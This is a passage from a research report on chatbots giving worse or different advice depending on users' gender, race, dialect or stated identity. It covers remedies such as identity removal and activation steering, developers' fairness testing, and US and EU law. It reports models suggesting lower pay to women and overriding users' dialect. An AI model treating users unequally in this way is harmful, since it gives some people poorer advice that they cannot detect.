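More importantly, the rewriting closed gaps between users without making answers less accurate. This matters because a model that was equally wrong for everyone would score zero on this measure of bias. Llama's accuracy after the rewriting was 80.5% on misconceptions and 50.8% on general knowledge, almost the same as when users stated no identity (80.3% and 51.0%).

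The greatest risk is that the first stage will remove something the user needed to say. The researchers reviewed 500 rewritten requests and agreed with 98.8% of them, which leaves about six mistakes. In one, the method deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, which changed the question. In another, it kept an irrelevant remark about being a full-time worker because the question was about working hours.

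An error rate of about 1% on trivia may not hold for advice. Few questions about common misconceptions depend on who is asking, but many medical questions do, and losing a relevant detail there does far more harm than keeping an irrelevant one. For example, if a filter deleted a user's mention of an eating disorder, the model would not give the safer answers that such a mention prompts. In health and law, the filter should keep any detail whose relevance is unclear, even if some bias remains.

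The method also adds two language-model steps whenever it finds an identity, and two more if it adapts the style, so answers take longer and cost more. It handles only stated identities. Zhang and colleagues leave cues from writing style and earlier conversations to future work, and those are harder to delete.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, but it didn't reliably reduce bias in Zhang and colleagues' test. It lowered bias in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and raised it in the other five. The large improvement on general knowledge came almost entirely from gpt-oss. On harmful requests, the instruction raised average bias by 32%, again mostly because of gpt-oss.

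The instruction's effect also depends on what the user mentions. When a user mentioned being born in 1985, the instruction cut the change in Llama's accuracy from 2.07 to 0.05, slightly better than deleting the remark (0.08). When a user mentioned an internship, the instruction didn't help, but deleting the remark cut the change from 0.81 to 0.05.

In 2026, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested an instruction to be fair, which worked on some topics but not others. Such instructions can also make models worse at recognising differences that matter. Developers who add one should test it on their particular model and task, and test it again after every update.

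### Steering a model away from correcting dialect

An instruction or a filter for stated identities does little about dialect, because dialect runs through the whole message. One option is to translate the message into standard English first, but that adds another model that can make mistakes, and some AAE speakers may object to having their words replaced. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* instead tested activation steering on six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

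The researchers computed a steering direction from 7,000 AAE tweets and their translations into standard English. For each layer, they averaged the model's activations after the beginnings of the AAE tweets, subtracted the average for the translations and scaled the difference to length one.

To find the layers that matter most, they then took 1,200 sentences with features of AAE and added random noise to the words that carried those features. They restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how far each restoration moved the model towards an ending in AAE. They steered only the four layers with the largest effect, steering more strongly where the effect was larger. They chose the overall strength separately for each model, using tweets that were not in the final test.

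The test was the choice between two endings for the start of an AAE tweet. The percentages of AAE endings were:

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Extra training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 33 | 39 | 43 | 57 |
| Phi-4 | 39 | 42 | 45 | 58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30 | 34 | 42 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43 | 44 | 52 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 44 | 49 | 51 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 45 | 54 | 65 |

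The "instruction" told the models to treat the two dialects as equivalent. Steering had by far the largest effect on every model, but the steered models still chose standard English in 34% to 50% of cases. Three AAE speakers from the research team also compared longer continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered one a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary one in 10%. They judged the steered text to be exaggerated in 5% of cases and the ordinary text in 35%.

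The starting figures are less certain than they look. Without steering, Gemma chose the AAE ending 63% of the time in the paper's earlier audit of the full set of tweets, but 43% of the time in the table. According to the paper, the two sets are not directly comparable, but random samples of the same tweets should not differ by 20 points. The comparison between remedies is more reliable because every method was tested on the same items.

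Steering four randomly chosen layers achieved about 30% to 70% of the reduction in the paper's main measure of bias that came from steering the layers selected by the search. A developer could therefore skip the search and still get part of the benefit.

Steering had modest side effects at the chosen strengths. Five of the models became up to 5% worse at predicting standard English text, as measured by perplexity, and Phi-3 became 19% worse. Scores on general knowledge and maths questions changed by no more than 2.5 points, within the margin of error. The side effects were much larger at the highest strength, where Phi-4's perplexity on standard English rose by 70% and it chose the standard English ending for standard English tweets only 68% of the time, down from 89%.

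It is unclear whether any of this improves advice. Many AAE speakers may not want a chatbot that writes in their dialect, so a preference for AAE endings helps mainly when the model is editing or continuing a user's own text. In a test closer to measuring understanding, the researchers had the models label each tweet's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. Steering raised the share of tweets that got the same label in both dialects by 4 to 14 percentage points, but the shared label could still be wrong. A better test would be to apply steering to the reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote for Lin and colleagues, and see whether the models solved more of them.

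Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Leaving it on for everyone exposes people who write in standard English to its side effects, while turning it on only for AAE speakers requires the system to identify them first.

### What users can do for themselves

Users can try to write better requests. Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's own prompts with a structured one that listed their finances, stated assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional trained in financial planning. The model then relied less on round numbers, and its recommended spending was steadier over people's lives. But when share prices moved, it still tended to let the mix of investments drift instead of advising people to rebalance.

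The improvement came mainly from the prompt's framing rather than the extra information in it. When the researchers added the full financial details to people's own prompts, the advice stayed much the same. Writing the framing required knowing what a good plan looks like, so the people who would benefit most from such a prompt are the least able to write it. A company could supply the framing by offering every user the same short form. This might narrow the demand-side gap, but the study did not test whether structured prompts bring groups closer together.

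Leaving out irrelevant traits is easier, but it can remove at most the supply-side part of a gap, which was the smaller part of the gender gap in investment advice. It can also backfire. Older versions of ChatGPT recommended less pay to people who gave no pronouns than to women. Users also have to judge for themselves which traits are irrelevant, which is hard in medicine. For example, someone who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy has no reason to mention that she is pregnant.

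A chatbot that asks clarifying questions takes over that judgement. The user only has to answer, though this still takes time and may put off someone in distress. In Kempermann and colleagues' experiment, extra facts only partly closed the safety gap for vulnerable users, so questions would not solve the whole problem. The chatbot should also ask everyone the same questions where it can, because asking only women about childcare would bring back the bias in another form.

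Memory controls help with cues that users gave long ago. Deleting a note from a chatbot's stored memory keeps it from the model, but the user has to know that the note affects unrelated answers, find it and keep checking for new ones. A dashboard like the one for Llama 2 could also show what the model seems to have inferred about the user. However, its probes may only be picking up clues in the text, and models sometimes keep using a guess after the user has corrected it.

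A developer could add a note from memory to the conversation only when it is relevant. A note that the user uses a wheelchair would then affect an answer about restaurants but not one about tax. Identity-robust generation uses the same kind of relevance check, which can make the same mistakes when applied to memory.

### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Cost and who bears it |
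|---|---|---|---|
| Broader training text | Little or poor text from a group | Changes style in small tests | Developer pays for new text |
| Representative raters | Groups missing among raters | Shifts values; advice untested | Developer recruits raters or discards data |
| Checking reward models on paired dialects | Scores that depend on dialect | Finds a problem but does not fix it | Developer pays speakers to write prompts |
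| Group-robust training | Majority outweighs minority | Gains, mostly with simulated groups and small models | Majority may get slightly worse answers |
| Answers tailored to groups | Groups want different answers | A proof and a test with coffee ratings | Users give up privacy |
| Removing irrelevant identity | Stated identity | Strong on factual questions | Developer pays for extra steps; some users lose a relevant detail |
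| Instruction to ignore identity | Stated identity | Mixed; sometimes widens gaps | Nearly free, but needs repeated testing |
| Activation steering | Preference for standard English | Strong on style; advice untested | Developer needs access to activations; standard English may suffer |
| Structured prompts | Groups write different requests | Better financial advice; group gaps untested | User needs knowledge, unless the company supplies a form |
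| Clarifying questions | Missing information | Extra facts help somewhat; group gaps untested | User spends time |
| Memory controls | Old or irrelevant notes | Effect on gaps untested | User has to find and check notes |

Tailoring answers to groups conflicts with removing the user's identity, because tailoring needs the cues that removal deletes. A developer therefore has to decide which remedy to use for each kind of request. Removing identity makes sense for a question about history or a salary, where the right answer is the same for everyone. For a question about medicine or a disability, it is safer to keep the detail and ask about it. Dialect needs separate treatment in both cases, because deleting "I am Black" from a message leaves the dialect in the rest of it.

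## Developer testing, legal duties and redress

Developers need to measure a gap in advice quality between users before they can choose a remedy that fits it. The main public record of their testing is the system card (Google calls its version a model card), a report on a model's abilities and risks that they publish when they release the model. Recent cards contain little evidence about whether a model gives some users worse advice.

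### What developers test and publish

Among developers, OpenAI has come closest to testing whether its models give some users worse advice because of who they are. In 2024, it announced that its test of users' names was now part of its standard evaluations and would inform decisions about future releases. OpenAI listed a first-person fairness test in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 and ran one again for GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a test in which a user gives a typically male or female first name, the model says hello, and the user makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o then rates the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes. The test does not vary race or measure whether the answers are equally good. The card presents the results in a chart without discussing them.

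The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they led to high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That may understate bias in newer models, because prompts that were unusually hard for GPT-4o mini may be less hard for them. If a new model scored 3% on the test, but the prompts were only three times as hard for it as ordinary requests, its true rate in normal use would be 1%, while the card would report 0.3%.

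None of the 12 sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is about bias. OpenAI may have run the name test without publishing it. The card includes a test for users under 18, but it checks whether the model applies stricter safety rules to them. The card also reports a score of 58.3 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, compared with 57.0 for the previous model. An average like this can rise while the advice to one group gets worse. OpenAI could check for that by adding names, dialects or stated identities to the same conversations and publishing any differences in the scores.

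Anthropic concentrates on politics, and in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) it calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". Its test checks whether a model treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The scores measure how evenly a model treats viewpoints rather than users, although a request can reveal the user's politics.

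Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark tests third-person fairness by asking about people in a short story, for example which of two people, one old and one young, struggled with a phone. If the story doesn't settle the question, a model should answer that it can't tell. The card also acknowledges that the quality of Claude's answers varies by language, and includes two multilingual tests.

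In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that their reports on major new models would discuss societal risks such as fairness and bias. Fortune (2025) recalled this promise when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for an older model, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for its approach to safety evaluation.

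| Published test | What varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first-person fairness | User's first name, male or female | Harmful stereotypes |
| OpenAI, users under 18 | Nothing; all users are under 18 | Compliance with stricter safety rules |
| Anthropic, even-handedness | Political viewpoint in the request | Depth, engagement and quality |
| Anthropic, question answering | People in a story | Stereotyped answers |
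| Anthropic, multilingual tests | Language of the question | Accuracy |

Only the first of the five tests varies who the user is, and none would detect a model recommending lower salaries to women unless a grader happened to call it a stereotype. Fortune links the attention to political balance partly to the Trump administration's rules for government purchases of AI. Such rules could also push developers to test for unequal advice.

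### Why users can't find the gap themselves

OpenAI acknowledges that individual users are unlikely to notice differences between groups, but that even rare patterns could do harm in aggregate. The salary figures that Born and colleagues collected for women and men overlap so much that one woman's answer would not look odd on its own.

To detect the gap reliably, she would have to send the same request many times as a woman and as a man. The number of requests needed for each is

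n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the gap in standard deviations. That comes to 50 requests each for the largest gap Born and colleagues found (d = 0.56) and 800 each for the smallest (d = 0.14). She would also need an account with no memory of her, since otherwise her "male" requests could still carry cues to her gender.

Someone who gets poor advice from a chatbot may never suspect it, whereas a rejected job applicant knows about the rejection and can complain. A system of redress that relies on complaints will therefore miss most cases, so someone other than the user has to check whether some users get worse advice because of who they are.

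### What an outside auditor would need

Auditors would first need access to the product that people use. The interface that developers sell to programmers normally lacks ChatGPT's stored memories and system prompt, and Wang, Ho and Koyejo found that answers in real accounts differed greatly from answers to direct queries. Auditors therefore need test accounts with memory switched on that they can fill with notes and past conversations and then reset. They also need permission to run these accounts in bulk. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it published the system messages from its 2024 study so that others could repeat the method.

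Developers would also have to log which model and which system prompt produced each answer. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through an audit, differences between the versions can be mistaken for differences in how the chatbot treats groups of users. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on September 1, 2026 and announced the next version ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that pace, a six-month audit could describe a product that no longer exists, unless the developer keeps the old version available or the auditor can rerun the test cheaply.

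The third need is for people who report their own traits. Developers could guess traits from chats instead, but such guesses often follow stereotypes, as Zaman and Garimella's study shows. Volunteers could tell an independent body their traits and let it link those traits to their chats, provided it publishes only group averages. This would protect them better than giving the developer a list of disabled or gay users. Recruiting enough volunteers would still be expensive.

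Auditors also have to decide what counts as failing. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against setting fixed outcomes for systems with so many uses, such as a rule that one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of another's. It recommends disclosing how a system is built and used, and evaluating it under different designs and inputs. Under an 80% rule for salary advice, a chatbot could pass while telling a man to ask for $100,000 and an otherwise identical woman to ask for $81,000. But disclosure alone doesn't oblige anyone to fix the gap, so a regulator would still need the power to act on the results.

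### Federal law in the United States

Discrimination law mostly governs institutions that make decisions about people. Federal employment law, for example, covers employers, unions and employment agencies. A chatbot that suggests a salary to a job applicant is normally none of these, and the applicant decides what salary to ask for.

Health law also covers some uses of a chatbot and not others. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", defined as any tool that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule applies to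 a hospital that uses a chatbot to help decide who needs a scan, but it doesn't protect a patient who asks the same chatbot about chest pain at home, unless the chatbot company itself runs a federally funded health programme. Even in a hospital, the duty to look for inputs such as race is poorly suited to chatbots, because a person's dialect can signal race when nobody has entered it.

The federal government has also retreated from enforcing laws against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing these laws, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact because an executive order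 can't repeal a statute.

This retreat affects some gaps in chatbot advice more than others. If a model recommends lower pay because a user chatted about budget travel, and women chat about it more often, the gap looks like disparate impact. If it recommends lower pay because the user wrote "I am a woman", the case looks more like direct unequal treatment, which the order does not change. But claims of unequal treatment usually require proof of intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when no developer chose the result. Evidence that a company knew about a gap and left it in place would strengthen such a claim, which gives companies a reason not to test for gaps.

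State law can be broader. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires businesses of every kind to serve people equally regardless of sex, race, disability and several other traits, so it could in principle cover a chatbot. Except in disability cases, though, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the discrimination was intentional.

Under consumer law, it doesn't matter who makes the decision. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices by most businesses, including chatbot companies. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Users can hardly avoid worse advice if they can't tell they're getting it, so the harder part would be proving the injury. Only the commission can enforce the Act, so individuals can't sue under it.

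### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law, SB 26-189, drops the old law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it also drops annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

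Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It would probably cover an employer who has a chatbot rank applicants, but probably not a person who asks a chatbot which jobs to apply for, because no institution is deciding anything about that person. Even in the employer's case, the developer may not be liable, because the law limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or contracted for, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

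Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new consumer rights, which include explanations of AI-assisted decisions, to the 1970 law on credit reports. These rights help someone turned down for a loan, but not a user who asked for too little money on a chatbot's advice, because there is no decision to explain.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in court. LawFuel reports that enforcement is on hold until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and that xAI need not file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules. The Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws could also affect the law.

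### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly according to what they are used for. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring, university admissions, credit scoring, health and life insurance, public benefits and emergency triage. General advice to a user about pay or savings is not on the list. Developers of high-risk systems must examine training data for bias that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

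Other parts of the act cover general chatbots, but they were not written to address unequal advice. Companies must tell people that they are talking to an AI. They must not exploit someone's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, which the act defines broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights. The accompanying code of practice singles out four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

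EU equality law may be more useful. Directives from 2000 and 2004 ban racial and sex discrimination, respectively, in goods and services available to the public. They also cover neutral practices that disadvantage a group without justification. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to plausibly counts as such a service. A company might reply that everyone gets the same service and only the content differs, and the 2004 directive exempts media content. The EU's general ban on discrimination by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation covers only employment, although some member states go further.

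These directives also require the company to show that there was no discrimination once a claimant presents facts that suggest it. A good counterfactual audit could supply those facts, which an individual user could not provide.

### Duties of human advisers

Human professionals owe duties to the people they advise. A registered investment adviser in the US has a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first and to understand the client's situation before recommending anything. A doctor must meet the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and explain the risks of treatment. Clients and patients can sue, and regulators can take away a licence.

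In IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, the finance professor Andrew Lo argues that chatbots have enough financial knowledge to replace human advisers but no fiduciary duty, and that the duty has "no teeth" without personal liability. Consumer law applies and users can try to sue for negligence, so the article overstates when it claims that they have no recourse if a chatbot is wrong, though it is unsettled how courts will treat such claims. The contrast with human advisers is also less sharp than it sounds because, as the article notes, stockbrokers and insurance agents have different duties from investment advisers, and a federal rule to cover more advice on retirement savings collapsed after the Trump administration stopped defending it.

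One argument for extending professional duties to chatbots is that people rely on them for the same questions they would ask an adviser or doctor, sometimes because they can't afford one. A duty to learn about the client would also address one cause of unequal advice, because a chatbot that has to ask about someone's tolerance for risk has less need to guess it from their gender. Chatbots are also easier to check than people, because an inspector can send a chatbot the same client's details a thousand times under different names, which is impossible with a human adviser.

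The main argument against imposing legal duties is that companies might respond by refusing to give advice. Poorer users would then have nobody to advise them, while wealthier users would go back to their advisers. Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation suggests that losing chatbot advice could be a serious loss, since most people would save and invest better by following it, even though women would end up with somewhat less than men. A duty to know each client would also push companies to collect more sensitive information. In the US, companies could also invoke free speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters need not register as advisers, but that exemption is less likely to cover a chatbot that tailors its answer to one person's savings.

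Professional duties also don't fully remedy unequal advice, because they concern each client separately. An adviser can give a man and a woman different plans, each defensible, without breaching either duty. The human advisers at the German bank that Bucher-Koenen and colleagues studied gave women more self-serving advice, even though they were professionals in a regulated industry.

A narrower duty would fit the problem better. The law could require developers to test whether advice on health, money and work is worse for some groups of users, publish the results, and fix any gaps they find. Full professional duties could apply when a company markets a chatbot as a financial adviser or a clinician. A few large companies would bear the cost of testing, and users would not have to prove anything themselves.

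Compensation would remain difficult to obtain even if a gap in salary advice were proven. A woman could not show that she would have received a higher figure as a man, because many women still get higher figures than many men. A regulator could more easily order the company to correct the model and notify users who had asked about pay, so that they could ask again before their next negotiation.
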